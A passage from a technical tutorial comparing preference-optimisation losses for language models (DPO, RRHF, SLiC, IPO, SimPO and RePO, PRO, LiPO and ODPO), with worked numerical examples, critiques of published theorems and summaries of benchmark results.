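| Offset | 0 | δ_ref | Changes the optimum |
| Likelihood term | SFT loss on the best response | None | Changes the optimum |
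| Link | Hinge | Logistic, with finite β | Approximates the hinge to within 0.693/β |

In the running example, RRHF's ranking term is 0. Summing token log-probabilities instead of averaging them raises the term to 18, and changing the offset from 0 to −21 returns the term to 0. Replacing the hinge with the logistic loss at β = 0.1 then gives the DPO loss of 0.554, or 5.54 after dividing by β.

Replacing the hinge with the logistic loss is the only approximate step, and it approximates the loss's value but doesn't preserve its minimisers. If the data always favour y_w, every policy with a gap of at least δ_ref minimises the hinge loss, including the reference policy. The logistic loss has no minimum on such data because it keeps falling as the gap widens.

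The two links also behave differently on conflicting labels. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer y_w and the dataset contains both verdicts in those proportions. The expected value of the limiting hinge is

0.8 × max(0, −z) + 0.2 × max(0, z)

which has its minimum at z = 0. The same holds for any split short of unanimity. A hinge with its offset at exactly δ_ref therefore learns nothing from noisy comparisons, as the best policy is the reference. DPO's minimum is at z = log(0.8/0.2)/β, which is 13.9 for β = 0.1 and 0.14 for β = 10. So the minima do converge, but only because a KL penalty that strong leaves the policy no room to move. RRHF mostly avoids the problem of conflicting labels, because a single reward model ranks all its responses to a prompt.

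### Why β and the reference cannot undo length normalisation

Write a and b for the policy's log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, and n_w and n_l for their lengths. RRHF compares the averages, while DPO uses the sums:

RRHF: a/n_w − b/n_l

DPO: β × (a − b − δ_ref)

These respond in the same way to every change in the policy only if the coefficients of a and b match. That requires β = 1/n_w and β = 1/n_l, which is possible only if the two responses have the same length. Changing the reference model can't help, because it only changes the constant δ_ref, which moves the threshold but doesn't affect the weight of a relative to b.

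In the running example, suppose both log-probabilities fall by 4, to −52 and −34. The DPO loss stays at 0.554 because the difference between them is unchanged. The averages become −1.3 and −1.7, so their gap widens from 0.3 to 0.4. If both log-probabilities rise by 12 instead, the DPO loss is still unchanged, but the averages tie at −0.9, which is the corner of RRHF's hinge. An equal fall in both log-probabilities improves the average-based ranking when the rejected response is shorter and harms it when the chosen response is shorter.

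A single β reproduces the per-token averages only if all responses in the dataset have the same length, not just the two within each pair. For example, a pair of 20-token responses needs β = 1/20, while a pair of 200-token responses needs β = 1/200. The derivation from RLHF also no longer holds after normalising, since the optimal policy under the KL-regularised objective determines the reward through the summed log-ratio.

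### One convex function for DPO, IPO and SLiC

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) varies the link and keeps the rest of DPO fixed. Its loss for a pair is f(βz), where f is a convex function with a negative slope at zero. The options for f come from binary classification, with the two labels here being which response won. The logistic function gives DPO, and a hinge gives what the paper calls SLiC.

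A squared function gives IPO (identity preference optimization), which Azar and colleagues developed partly to address DPO's tendency to widen gaps without limit. Papers often write its loss as (z − 1/(2β))². This matches the version below, up to a constant factor, if β there is replaced by 2β.

The table applies the three functions to the running example, where u = βz = 0.3. For this pair in isolation, the last two columns give the value of u that minimises the expected loss when 80% or all of the labels favour y_w.

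| Method | f(u) | Loss at u = 0.3 | Best u, 80% agreement | Best u, unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + exp(−u)) | 0.554 | 1.39 | None (grows without limit) |
| IPO | (u − 1)² | 0.49 | 0.6 | 1 |
| SLiC, as Tang and colleagues define it | max(0, 1 − u) | 0.7 | 1 | Any u of 1 or more |

When 80% of people prefer one response, DPO's loss is lowest when u equals the log-odds of that preference, and IPO's is lowest when u equals the majority's lead (80% minus 20%). The hinge loss is lowest at u = 1 whether the majority is 80% or 51%, so a model trained with it learns which response people prefer but not how strongly.

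Tang and colleagues prove that for any such f, the policy with the lowest loss is also the optimal KL-regularised policy for the reward function fitted by minimising the same f on the same data. This generalises the argument behind DPO and doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry model. But the fitted reward depends on f, so the theorem doesn't imply that DPO, IPO and SLiC share an optimum.

Their SLiC also differs from the SLiC-HF loss because it subtracts δ_ref and omits the likelihood term. The original ranking term, as given in *RePO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), contains no reference model. In the running example with β = 0.1, the generalised version reaches zero when δ_θ reaches δ_ref + 1/β = −11, while SLiC-HF's ranking term reaches zero at +1. These thresholds are equal only for pairs with δ_ref + 1/β = 1, for example when β is 1 and the reference gives both responses the same probability,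 so results about one form of SLiC don't automatically apply to the other.

#### The Taylor expansion

To see how these losses keep the policy near the reference, Tang and colleagues expand f around z = 0:

average of f(βz) ≈ f(0) + f′(0) × β × (average of z) + ½ × f″(0) × β² × (average of z²)

Since f′(0) is negative, minimising the middle term raises z, which moves the policy towards the preferred responses. The last term penalises departures from the reference gap in either direction. For DPO the approximation is log 2 − βz/2 + (βz)²/8. In the running example this is 0.5544, which matches the exact loss to four decimal places.

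The ratio of f″(0) to |f′(0)| determines how strong the regularising part is relative to the preference part. It is 1/2 for DPO's logistic function and 1 for IPO's squared one, so near the reference DPO behaves like IPO with half the β.

The resemblance ends farther out. The quadratic approximation to DPO has a minimum at z = 2/β, or 20 in the example, where the true logistic loss is still falling. SLiC's hinge is a straight line around z = 0, so the expansion contains no regularising part at all. What restrains the policy is the corner at u = 1, which a local expansion can't detect. (The limiting hinge from DPO has its corner at z = 0 and so has no expansion there.)

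Past the corner, the hinge loss stops widening the gap, the squared loss narrows it, and the logistic loss keeps widening it with less and less weight. Tang and colleagues show this with a policy that chooses among three responses, trained on data in which y_1 always beats y_2 and y_3, and y_2 always beats y_3. With β = 1 and a uniform reference, the policy trained with the logistic loss always chose y_1, while those trained with the hinge and squared losses stayed closer to uniform.

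The squared penalty in the expansion also differs from the KL penalty in RLHF because it averages over responses in the dataset, whereas the KL divergence averages over responses sampled from the policy. Tang and colleagues show that the two have the same gradient if the dataset's responses come from the current policy. With a fixed dataset the two can differ, and they construct a small example in which gradient descent on the squared penalty leads to a minimum far from the reference. When they trained summarisation models, the two penalties rose together while the policy stayed close to the reference, but the relationship weakened at small β, when the policy moved farther away.

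In the same summarisation experiments, six choices of f gave similar trade-offs between quality and KL divergence when each was used with a suitable β. An 11-billion-parameter preference model supplied the labels and judged the results. The best β was around 1 for the squared loss and around 10 for the logistic loss. Comparing two choices of f at the same β can therefore make a difference in scale look like a difference in method.

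### RePO and Cho's hinge version of DPO

The same limit connects the reference-free methods. SimPO applies a logistic link to the gap between average log-probabilities, written M here, and subtracts a constant γ:

L_SimPO = −log σ(βM − γ)

In the form "β × (gap − offset)", SimPO's offset is γ/β. Wu and colleagues hold this ratio fixed at a value m as β grows. The loss divided by β then tends to max(0, m − M), where M is the gap. They call this limit RePO (ReLU-based preference optimization), because ReLU is the function max(0, x). If γ stays fixed instead, the offset shrinks to zero and the limit is max(0, −M), which is RRHF's ranking term for two responses. So RePO amounts to RRHF on one pair of responses, with a positive offset added and the likelihood term removed.

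Strictly, the convergence applies to SimPO's gradient divided by β. The lemma in the RePO paper omits this division, and without it the gradient grows with β for any pair whose margin is below the offset. Wu and colleagues argue that a constant factor makes little difference to training with Adam, which normalises the size of updates.

SimPO's usual settings are already close to this limit. With β = 10 and m = 0.4, which Wu and colleagues used for one of their models, SimPO's loss divided by β is 0.131 for the running example, and RePO's loss is 0.1. For DPO with β = 0.1, the loss divided by β was 5.54, compared with a limit of 0. SimPO's β is a hundred times larger than DPO's partly because SimPO multiplies it by an average over tokens and DPO by a sum. For two 100-token responses, β = 10 on the averages has the same effect as β = 0.1 on the sums.

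In Wu and colleagues' experiments, SimPO improved as β rose from 1 to 10 and then levelled off near RePO's results. With m = 0.4, RePO ignored 48% of the training pairs at step 200 and 58% at step 400 because their gaps had passed the cutoff. Wu and colleagues also replaced DPO's logistic link with a hinge while keeping the reference model, and this version scored somewhat higher than ordinary DPO on chat benchmarks.

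Their theoretical argument for the hinge is less convincing. On a bounded interval, max(0, −x) is (up to a constant factor) the largest convex function that never exceeds the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a misordered pair and 0 otherwise. Wu and colleagues conclude that minimising the hinge also minimises the number of errors. This is true for a single pair, but not always for an average over many pairs, where one badly misordered pair can outweigh several slightly misordered ones.

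Cho, in *Continued musing on DPO*, a blog post, arrives at a hinge from a different direction. The post gives the policy and the reference separate weights, β and γ (unrelated to SimPO's γ):

max(0, γ × δ_ref − β × δ_θ)

With γ = β, this is β times the limiting hinge. Cho wants the extra parameter because two reference models can rank all responses identically and still have gaps of different sizes. If one model's probabilities are proportional to a power α of the other's, every δ_ref changes by a factor of α. Adjusting γ can correct for this, but DPO lacks that parameter. In the running example, γ = 0 gives an offset of 0, γ = β/2 gives −10.5, and γ = β gives −21.

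When the policy starts as a copy of the reference, Cho's loss for a pair is max(0, (γ − β) × δ_ref). If γ is larger than β, training begins only on pairs the reference already ranks correctly. If γ is smaller, it begins only on pairs the reference ranks incorrectly. If they are equal, every pair has zero loss.

With its logistic link, DPO starts with a loss of log 2 and a weight of 0.5 for every pair, whatever the sign of δ_ref. Cho's inference that ordinary DPO also starts with a loss close to zero and learns very little, mainly from pairs that were already correct, therefore does not follow. The problem comes from putting a hinge's corner at the starting point. Tang and colleagues' SLiC avoids it with an offset of 1/β, which makes the loss start at 1.

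### Negative targets

Cho also points out that when the reference prefers the rejected response, the hinge version of DPO doesn't require the new model to reverse that preference. This happens in the running example, where the hinge limit is 0 although δ_θ is −18, and it would be 0 for any gap above −21. Yang and colleagues describe DPO as margin ranking with a target that can be negative. They call the policies with δ_ref < δ_θ < 0 an "undesirable solution space" because these policies improve on the reference but still favour the rejected response.

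From this they derive a theorem. It states that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if

δ_ref > −(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) / β

for every pair in the data, which means that the optimal RLHF policy must rank every chosen response first. In an appendix they accept that the substitution in DPO's derivation works whatever the sign of the optimal gap. Their claim is that the two objectives nevertheless have different optima when the condition fails.

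#### Testing the theorem on Bradley–Terry data

Take the running example again, with β = 0.1, and suppose 80% of annotators prefer the chosen response. Under the Bradley–Terry model the reward difference is log 4, or 1.39. The condition requires more than 2.1, so it fails. With labels in their true proportions, the expected DPO loss is

−0.8 × log σ(βz) − 0.2 × log σ(−βz)

Its derivative with respect to βz is σ(βz) − 0.8, which is zero at βz = 1.39. The minimum is therefore at z = 13.9, or δ_θ = −7.1. The KL-regularised optimum has the same gap, since adding the reward difference divided by β to δ_ref gives −21 + 13.9 = −7.1.

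The calculation doesn't depend on the sign of the result. For any reward difference Δr, the derivative is σ(βz) − σ(Δr), and the only minimum is at βz = Δr. If the policy in the example reached a gap of 0, σ(βz) would be 0.89, and gradient descent would push the gap back towards −7.1. The DPO policy would end up giving the rejected response the higher probability because the optimal policy for the KL-regularised objective does too. The "only if" half of the theorem is therefore false for full Bradley–Terry data, provided the model is flexible enough to represent the optimal policy. Tang and colleagues' result about optimal policies doesn't include the theorem's condition either.

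The error comes from changing the data partway through the proof. For the "if" half, Yang and colleagues use Bradley–Terry labels, with each verdict appearing at its proper frequency. For the "only if" half, they use a pair whose label always points the same way. They start from the RLHF optimum, widen its gap slightly and observe that the DPO loss falls. With one-directional labels, however, the loss would fall for any reward difference and any δ_ref, including those that satisfy the condition, so the same step would refute the "if" half if it were applied to those labels too.

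#### What survives with finite labels

Real datasets usually have one label per pair, so most pairs point in only one direction. Even if 80% of the population preferred the same response, three independent labels would be unanimous 52% of the time. On a unanimous pair, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap widens, while RLHF with the true reward would stop at a finite gap. Yang and colleagues are right that the optima differ in this situation, but the difference doesn't depend on the sign of δ_ref.

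The difference is also not specific to DPO. A reward model fitted to the same unanimous labels with the logistic loss would also push its reward difference towards infinity. The theorem compares DPO trained on observed labels with RLHF that uses the true reward, which no RLHF system has. In practice, both a reward model and a policy share parameters across prompts, so a similar pair with the opposite label can limit how far training pushes either one. Training also stops after a limited number of steps.

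The sign of δ_ref does affect where a gap stands when training stops. For a unanimous pair, the gradient always points towards a wider gap, so a policy can leave the "undesirable" region. Premature satisfaction can make this very slow, because the gradient weight at δ_θ = 0 is only σ(β × δ_ref). In the dataset that Yang and colleagues examined, δ_ref had a standard deviation of about 47. With β = 0.1, a pair with δ_ref = −47 would have a weight of only 0.009 at δ_θ = 0, compared with 0.5 at the start of training. With β = 0.01 the weight would still be 0.38, though the factor β in front of the gradient would make every update smaller under plain gradient descent. None of this is visible in the average training loss, because a pair well above its reference gap has a low loss whichever response the policy prefers.

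Yang and colleagues report that 45.5% of pairs violated their condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. The average reward difference divided by β was only 0.20, so the average reward difference was 0.02. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a difference of 0.02 would mean annotators chose the better response 50.5% of the time, barely above chance. The reward scores are probably on some other scale, and if so, the 45.5% is little more than the share of pairs with a negative δ_ref.

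A second experiment tests slow training more directly. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the reference on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. The share of pairs with a negative δ_ref rose from 53% at the lowest setting to 60% at the highest. They then trained on the remaining pairs, using either DPO or a version of the loss with a corrective offset. The fraction of pairs in the undesirable region rose early in training and fell as gaps crossed zero, but DPO left more pairs there and scored lower on benchmarks. Since both runs started from the same damaged model, the comparison suggests that a strongly negative offset does slow DPO down at ordinary training lengths.

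## Ranking more than two responses

Labelling often covers more than two responses per prompt. An annotator who has read a long prompt can rank several answers with little extra effort, and a reward model can score as many as the policy generates. RRHF sums a hinge loss over all pairs in such a list. Tang and Feng (2025) note in *Beyond Pairwise* that the developers of InstructGPT also split rankings into all pairs, while many academic studies keep only the highest- and lowest-scoring responses.

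A list of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 3 for K = 3 and 28 for K = 8. These pairs carry less information than the same number of separate comparisons, because a ranking can't contain a cycle. Three separate comparisons among three responses have eight possible outcomes, of which six are rankings and two are cycles. Summing a loss over pairs still treats each pair as its own observation. A loss can instead assign a probability to the whole ordering.

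We can compare the two approaches by adding a third response, C, to the running example. The annotator ranks the 40-token response A first, the 20-token response B second and C third.

| | Tokens | Log-probability, policy | Average per token | Log-probability, reference | Implicit reward (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | −48 | −1.2 | −50 | +0.2 |
| B | 20 | −30 | −1.5 | −29 | −0.1 |
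| C | 30 | −42 | −1.4 | −40 | −0.2 |

The implicit rewards are in the right order. The averages are not, because C's is above B's.

### The Plackett–Luce model

The usual model of a whole ordering comes from Duncan Luce (1959) and Robin Plackett (1975). It describes ranking as a series of choices. The annotator picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on. At each step the chance of picking a response is proportional to the exponential of its reward. For three responses,

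p(A, then B, then C) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B) + exp(r_C)) × exp(r_B) / (exp(r_B) + exp(r_C))

With two responses only the first choice matters, and the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model.

In an appendix to the DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues substitute the log-ratio form of the reward into this model. Each reward is s_k + β log Z(x), where s_k is the implicit reward of the response in place k. Every exponential in a fraction then contains the same factor Z(x)^β, which cancels. The list form of the DPO loss is

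L = −Σ log( exp(s_k) / (exp(s_k) + exp(s_{k+1}) + … + exp(s_K)) )

with the sum running from k = 1 to K − 1. In the example the loss is 0.880 for the first choice and 0.644 for the second, or 1.52 in total. This means that the implicit rewards give the annotator's ordering a probability of about 22%, up from one in six at the start of training. Summing the ordinary DPO loss over the three pairs gives 1.71 instead, down from 2.08.

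Under the Plackett–Luce model, the chance that A ranks above C is σ(r_A − r_C) whatever else is on the list. Each pair therefore follows the Bradley–Terry model, and given enough data, fitting the pairs separately recovers the same rewards as fitting the full ranking. Zhu, Jiao and Jordan (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove guarantees for both approaches when the reward is a linear function of known features. With large samples, the full ranking likelihood gives more precise estimates. The paper's finite-sample bounds are better for splitting into pairs, but Zhu and colleagues suspect that this is because the proof is loose.

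This advantage depends on people ranking as the model describes. The model assumes that the outcomes of pairs with no response in common are independent. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) uses this assumption to extract K/2 independent comparisons from a single ranking of K items. But as noted in the paper, a person ranking several copies of the same two items would be unlikely to judge each pair independently.

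### Preference Ranking Optimization

Song, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, applied the same series of choices without a reference model. Their method, PRO, uses the length-normalised log-likelihood p_k as the score. In its basic form the loss for a list of n responses is

L_PRO = −Σ log( exp(p_k) / (exp(p_k) + … + exp(p_n)) ) − c × log π_θ(y_1 | x)

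The last part is a likelihood term on the top-ranked response. Its weight c is 0.05(n − 1)², or 0.05 for a pair and 0.8 for a list of five.

For two responses, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(p_w) gives

exp(p_w) / (exp(p_w) + exp(p_l)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(p_w − p_l))) = σ(p_w − p_l)

so the ranking part is −log σ(p_w − p_l). This is DPO's logistic form with averages in place of sums, an offset of zero and β = 1. For A and B it equals −log σ(0.3) = 0.554, which matches the DPO loss only by coincidence.

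With β = 1 and log-probabilities averaged per token, the logistic curve is nearly straight over the relevant range. The gradient weight falls to 0.1 only when the average gap reaches 2.2, at which point a typical token of the chosen response is about nine times as probable as one of the rejected response. Until then, the ranking term keeps pushing the two responses apart strongly.

The next table compares the ranking part of PRO's loss with two sums over pairs, leaving out likelihood terms. All three are computed from the averages of A, B and C. The "push" is the negative gradient of the loss with respect to each average, so a positive number means a training step tends to raise that average.

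| Ranking loss | Value | Push on A | Push on B | Push on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of hinges (RRHF) | 0.10 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Sum of logistic losses | 1.90 | +0.88 | +0.10 | −0.98 |
| PRO | 1.68 | +0.61 | +0.24 | −0.84 |

The hinges act only on B and C, the one pair in the wrong order. Both logistic losses also keep raising A, which already has the highest average. In the sum over pairs, every worse response adds its own push on A, so the total can grow with the length of the list, up to K − 1. In PRO, A appears in only one choice, so the push on it cannot exceed 1, however long the list is.

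#### Temperatures

The full version of PRO also uses the sizes of the rewards. In the k-th choice, it divides the average of each lower-ranked response i by a temperature, 1/(r_k − r_i), which should penalize much worse responses more than slightly worse ones. The response in place k gets the smallest of these temperatures. With two responses, both temperatures are equal, and the ranking part becomes −log σ((r_w − r_l)(p_w − p_l)). The reward difference replaces β, so it scales the gap rather than acting as an offset.

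With three or more responses, the formula doesn't always do what Song and colleagues intended. Suppose A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. In the first choice, the temperatures turn their averages of −1.2, −1.5 and −1.4 into scores of −2.4, −1.5 and −2.8. B now has the highest score, and the first choice pushes it down by 0.60 but C by only 0.32. This happens because averages are always negative, so multiplying one by a smaller reward difference gives a higher score. For averages around −1.4, increasing the reward difference strengthens the penalty only until the difference reaches about 0.7.

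The same choice pushes A up by 1.52, more than it pushes the other two down combined. Raising all three averages equally would therefore lower the loss, so the temperatures have some of the same effect as a likelihood term. This may help explain an ablation by Song and colleagues. With the likelihood term, removing the temperatures changed the average reward by less than half a point on a scale of 100. Without it, removing them cut the reward from 53.3 to 46.2 on pairs and from 59.7 to 32.3 on one set of three-response lists. Both temperatures are the same on pairs, so the drop there must come from removing the scaling.

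### LiPO and its pair weights

*LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) treats preference training as learning to rank, the branch of machine learning used to order search results. The prompt corresponds to the query and the responses to the documents. Each response has a quality label ψ between 0 and 1, and its score is DPO's implicit reward s. Different ranking losses give different training methods. The logistic loss summed over pairs is DPO when there are K = 2 responses, and the hinge version is SLiC with a reference model.

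The Plackett–Luce loss uses only the order of the labels. It treats a list labelled 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 exactly like one labelled 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. The method that Liu, Qin and colleagues recommend, LiPO-λ, keeps the sum over pairs but gives each pair a weight:

L = Σ Δ_ij × log(1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j))), summed over pairs with ψ_i > ψ_j

Δ_ij = |G_i − G_j| × |1/D_i − 1/D_j|

Here G_i = 2^ψ_i − 1 is the gain from response i, and D_i = log(1 + rank of i) is a discount that increases down the list. The rank is the response's current position when sorted by the policy's scores, so the weights change during training. Discounted cumulative gain, a standard measure of search quality, is the sum of G_i / D_i over the list. The weight Δ_ij is the amount this measure would change if responses i and j swapped places.

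Suppose the labels of A, B and C are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. With base-2 logarithms, the weights are 0.17 for A against B, 0.40 for A against C and 0.04 for B against C. Misordering the best and worst responses therefore counts about nine times as much as misordering the lower two. In PRO's first choice, B would have been the main competitor to A.

With two responses, one always ranks first and the other second, so the weight depends only on the difference in gain. LiPO-λ is then DPO with more weight on clearer preferences. If the labels record only which response won, every pair has the same weight and the loss equals DPO's up to a constant factor.

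Gaikwad assigns LambdaRank, the source of these weights, a different canonical form from those of DPO, RRHF and the Plackett–Luce loss. This classification is questionable because Gaikwad's criterion for having any canonical form is that pairs with the same prompt have equal weight, and LambdaRank weights them unequally by design.

#### Comparison with DPO

Liu, Qin and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter model on Reddit summaries and on the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dialogue data. The fine-tuned starting model generated eight responses to each prompt, and an 11-billion-parameter ranking model compared every pair. Each response's label was its average probability of winning. The pairwise methods used all the pairs, so all methods were trained on the same responses. The table gives win rates against the reference texts in the fine-tuning data, as judged by the ranking model or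 by PaLM 2, a separate language model.

| Loss | Summaries, ranking model | Summaries, PaLM 2 | Dialogue, ranking model | Dialogue, PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge, all pairs | 87.2% | 67.2% | 89.7% | 42.1% |
| DPO, all pairs | 88.5% | 67.1% | 91.1% | 44.8% |
| DPO, Plackett–Luce | 88.3% | 67.1% | 90.6% | 43.3% |
| LiPO-λ | 90.6% | 68.3% | 92.6% | 47.9% |

The Plackett–Luce form did no better than summing DPO over pairs. LiPO-λ came first in every column, but the ranking model used for scoring had also supplied the training labels, and the 95% intervals in the PaLM 2 evaluation of summaries, about ±1.1 points, overlap. The dialogue result is clearer. Human raters also preferred LiPO-λ, choosing its summary as the best of three 40% of the time, against 19% for DPO and 16% for the Plackett–Luce form. With an 11-billion-parameter policy, LiPO-λ's lead over DPO in the PaLM 2 evaluation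 of dialogue shrank from 3.1 points to 1.0.

Liu, Qin and colleagues label the Plackett–Luce row "PRO" as well. Its loss shares PRO's series of choices, but it uses summed log-ratios instead of averages and omits PRO's temperatures and likelihood term. The result is therefore weak evidence about PRO as Song and colleagues trained it.

### Evidence on list length

A longer list can help by including a better top response, by including more varied bad ones, or by recording the order of the responses in between. Experiments by Song and colleagues suggest that the order contributes least. They trained LLaMA-7B on Anthropic's dialogue data and scored it with a different reward model from the one that ranked the lists. Training on the original pairs gave scores of 55.4 for PRO, 52.8 for DPO and 52.3 for RRHF. Adding a ChatGPT response to each pair raised these to 68.0, 64.1 and 63.1.

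However, fine-tuning on only the best response in each of these lists scored 63.8, compared with 48.8 for the original chosen replies, so most of the improvement seems to come from having a better response to copy. When Song and colleagues kept only the first choice in PRO's series, which separates the best response from the rest, the score fell by just 0.2 points, and by 0.6 on lists with an added Alpaca response. Extending the lists to five responses helped consistently when the extra ones came from ChatGPT, but only a little when they all came from Alpaca.

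*Ordinal Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and Yin, 2024) tested DPO on lists of eight responses. Mistral-7B was trained on the best response against the worst, on the best against each of the other seven, and on all 28 pairs. With GPT-4 as judge, the trained models beat the starting model 74.8%, 86.7% and 82.8% of the time, respectively. Using seven rejected responses instead of one raised the win rate by about 12 points, but also ranking those seven against each other gave no further gain on this benchmark. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the three versions were within two points of one another.

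Tang and Feng got the opposite result for pairs. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on lists of five responses ranked by a reward model, and compared DPO with Plackett–Luce losses that stop after one or two choices. They measured win rates on two chat benchmarks, one of which, AlpacaEval, also has a win rate corrected for response length.

| Training | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
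|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one pair | 41.2% | 40.2% | 32.6% |
| DPO, all pairs implied by the top two | 33.0% | 38.5% | 29.6% |
| Plackett–Luce, best of five | 41.3% | 48.1% | 35.6% |
| Plackett–Luce, top two of five | 40.1% | 47.7% | 35.8% |

Here, adding pairs made DPO worse. The two studies used different starting models and built their lists differently. Zhao, Wang and Yin included the two best and two worst of nine responses, which may have made the responses in their pairs easier to tell apart. The Plackett–Luce losses beat single-pair DPO by about eight points on plain AlpacaEval but not after the correction for length, so longer answers probably explain much of that gain.

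Tang and Feng also varied the number of responses and how many of them were ranked, using a loss based on a different choice model that depends only on the order of responses, not the sizes of their rewards. When only the best response was labelled, going from two responses to five raised the plain AlpacaEval win rate from 48.7% to 51.2% and left Arena-Hard almost unchanged. With five responses, ranking the top two gave 53.0% on AlpacaEval, the top three 52.6% and the full order 51.1%. The standard errors are about 1.7 points, so these differences are weak evidence for any particular ranking depth, but they give no sign that a complete ranking helps. Tang and Feng suggest that the order of the lower responses is harder to judge and adds noise.

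A larger pool of responses can also help when training uses only one pair from it. In *DCRM* (2025), a study of how to select good pairs, training LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on pairs chosen from pools of five responses raised its score on one benchmark from 12.6 to 22.4. With pools of eight, the score was 23.4.

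## Offsets: requiring the preferred response to win by a set amount

An annotator comparing two responses can also say how much better one is. LiPO uses this information to weight pairs. ODPO (DPO with an offset) puts it inside the logistic function, so a clearer preference requires a wider gap between the responses' implicit rewards.

### Deriving ODPO

Amini and colleagues start by interpreting the Bradley–Terry model as a model of noisy judgement. Suppose an annotator perceives each response's reward plus some random noise and picks the response that looks better. If the noise terms are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve), their difference follows the logistic distribution. The probability that the chosen response looks better is then σ(r̂_w − r̂_l), as in the Bradley–Terry model, where r̂_w and r̂_l are DPO's implicit rewards for the chosen and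 rejected responses.

Now consider the chance that the chosen response looks better by more than some amount Δ. Writing R_w and R_l for the perceived rewards,

P(R_w − R_l > Δ) = 1 − σ(Δ − (r̂_w − r̂_l)) = σ(r̂_w − r̂_l − Δ)

(The published proof gives the variance of the logistic distribution as 1. It is π²/3, but the proof doesn't use it.) The negative logarithm of this probability is the ODPO loss:

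L_ODPO = −log σ(β(δ_θ − δ_ref) − Δ)

With Δ = 0, this is the DPO loss. In the running example with β = 0.1, the implicit rewards differ by 0.3, so the chosen response has a 57% chance of looking better but a 45% chance of looking better by more than 0.5. Setting Δ = 0.5 raises the loss from 0.554 to 0.798 and the gradient weight from 0.43 to 0.55. In log-probability units, the offset rises by Δ/β = 5, from −21 to −16.

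Unlike DPO, ODPO with a positive offset isn't a true maximum-likelihood method. In the example, the preferred response has a 45% chance of looking better by more than 0.5, and the rejected response has a 31% chance. In the remaining 24% of cases, neither response wins by that much, and the loss assigns these cases no label. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) makes this point about such losses. A proper likelihood for graded preferences would need a probability for each grade, with boundaries between the grades.

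### The logarithm of the reward difference

Amini and colleagues set the offset to

Δ = α × f(score of y_w − score of y_l)

where f is an increasing function and α controls its strength. They mostly use α = 1 and the logarithm for f. The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so whenever the scores differ by less than 1, ODPO requires a smaller gap than DPO does.

How often this happens depends on the scale of the scores. In their sentiment experiment, a classifier gave each movie review a reward below 0.5 if it was negative and above 1.5 if positive. Two reviews with opposite sentiments therefore had an offset between 0 and 0.69, while two with the same sentiment had an offset below −0.69. In the toxicity experiment, if the rewards were classifier probabilities, no offset was above zero. Rescaling the rewards from 0–1 to 0–100 would add 4.6 to every offset.

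To see what a logged offset does, write d for the reward difference and u for β(δ_θ − δ_ref). The loss becomes

−log σ(u − log d) = log(1 + d × exp(−u))

At the start of training, when u = 0, the gradient weight is d/(1 + d). This is 0.01 for a reward difference of 0.01, 0.5 for a difference of 1 and 0.67 for a difference of 2. Later, when u is large, the weight is roughly d times DPO's. So when rewards are on a small scale, the logarithmic offset mainly serves to give near-ties almost no weight in training.

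### ODPO's experiments

In the sentiment experiment, Amini and colleagues trained GPT2-Large to write positive movie reviews. They ran DPO and ODPO with many values of β and plotted each run's reward against its KL divergence from the SFT model. A run is on the Pareto front if no other run does at least as well on both measures and better on one. With 5,000, 7,500 and 10,000 preference pairs, ODPO accounted for 100%, 66% and 100% of the runs on the front.

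These shares don't show how far ahead ODPO was. A comparison at β = 0.5 is more informative:

| Preference pairs | DPO reward | ODPO reward | DPO KL | ODPO KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 7,500 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 4.13 | 3.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 32.3 | 18.7 |

The 90% intervals for reward don't overlap at any size, while those for KL do. ODPO therefore got a higher reward without moving measurably farther from the SFT model.

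In the toxicity experiment, GPT-Neo (2.7 billion parameters) continued prompts chosen for their toxicity. With 8,000 and 9,000 pairs, every run on the front used ODPO, which cut toxicity nearly in half while DPO barely reduced it. With 10,000 pairs, ODPO accounted for 57% of the runs on the front. If all the offsets were negative, as seems likely, the improvement must have come from giving near-ties less weight than clear preferences, not from requiring wider gaps.

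The summarisation test used human quality scores from 1 to 7. Amini and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model and had GPT-4 compare summaries of 100 posts. ODPO's win rates over DPO at five sampling temperatures, from 0 to 1, were 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57%. With 100 posts, the standard error is about 5 points, so only the 62% is clearly above chance. One such result in five is weak evidence that ODPO summarises better than DPO.

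### Offsets that only change the reference model

Some offsets turn ODPO back into DPO with a different reference model. Suppose the offset is a difference between two terms, each of which depends on one response:

Δ = φ(y_w) − φ(y_l)

Define a new reference by reweighting the old one,

π̃(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(φ(y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. The gap under π̃ is δ_ref + (φ(y_w) − φ(y_l))/β, because Z(x) cancels. Subtracting this gap from δ_θ and multiplying by β gives β(δ_θ − δ_ref) − Δ, which is ODPO's logit. The two losses are therefore equal for every policy.

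Conversely, if ODPO equals DPO with some other reference π̃ and the same β on every possible pair, then Δ must equal β times the difference between the gaps under π̃ and π_ref. This is a difference of per-response terms, with φ(y) = β log(π̃(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)).

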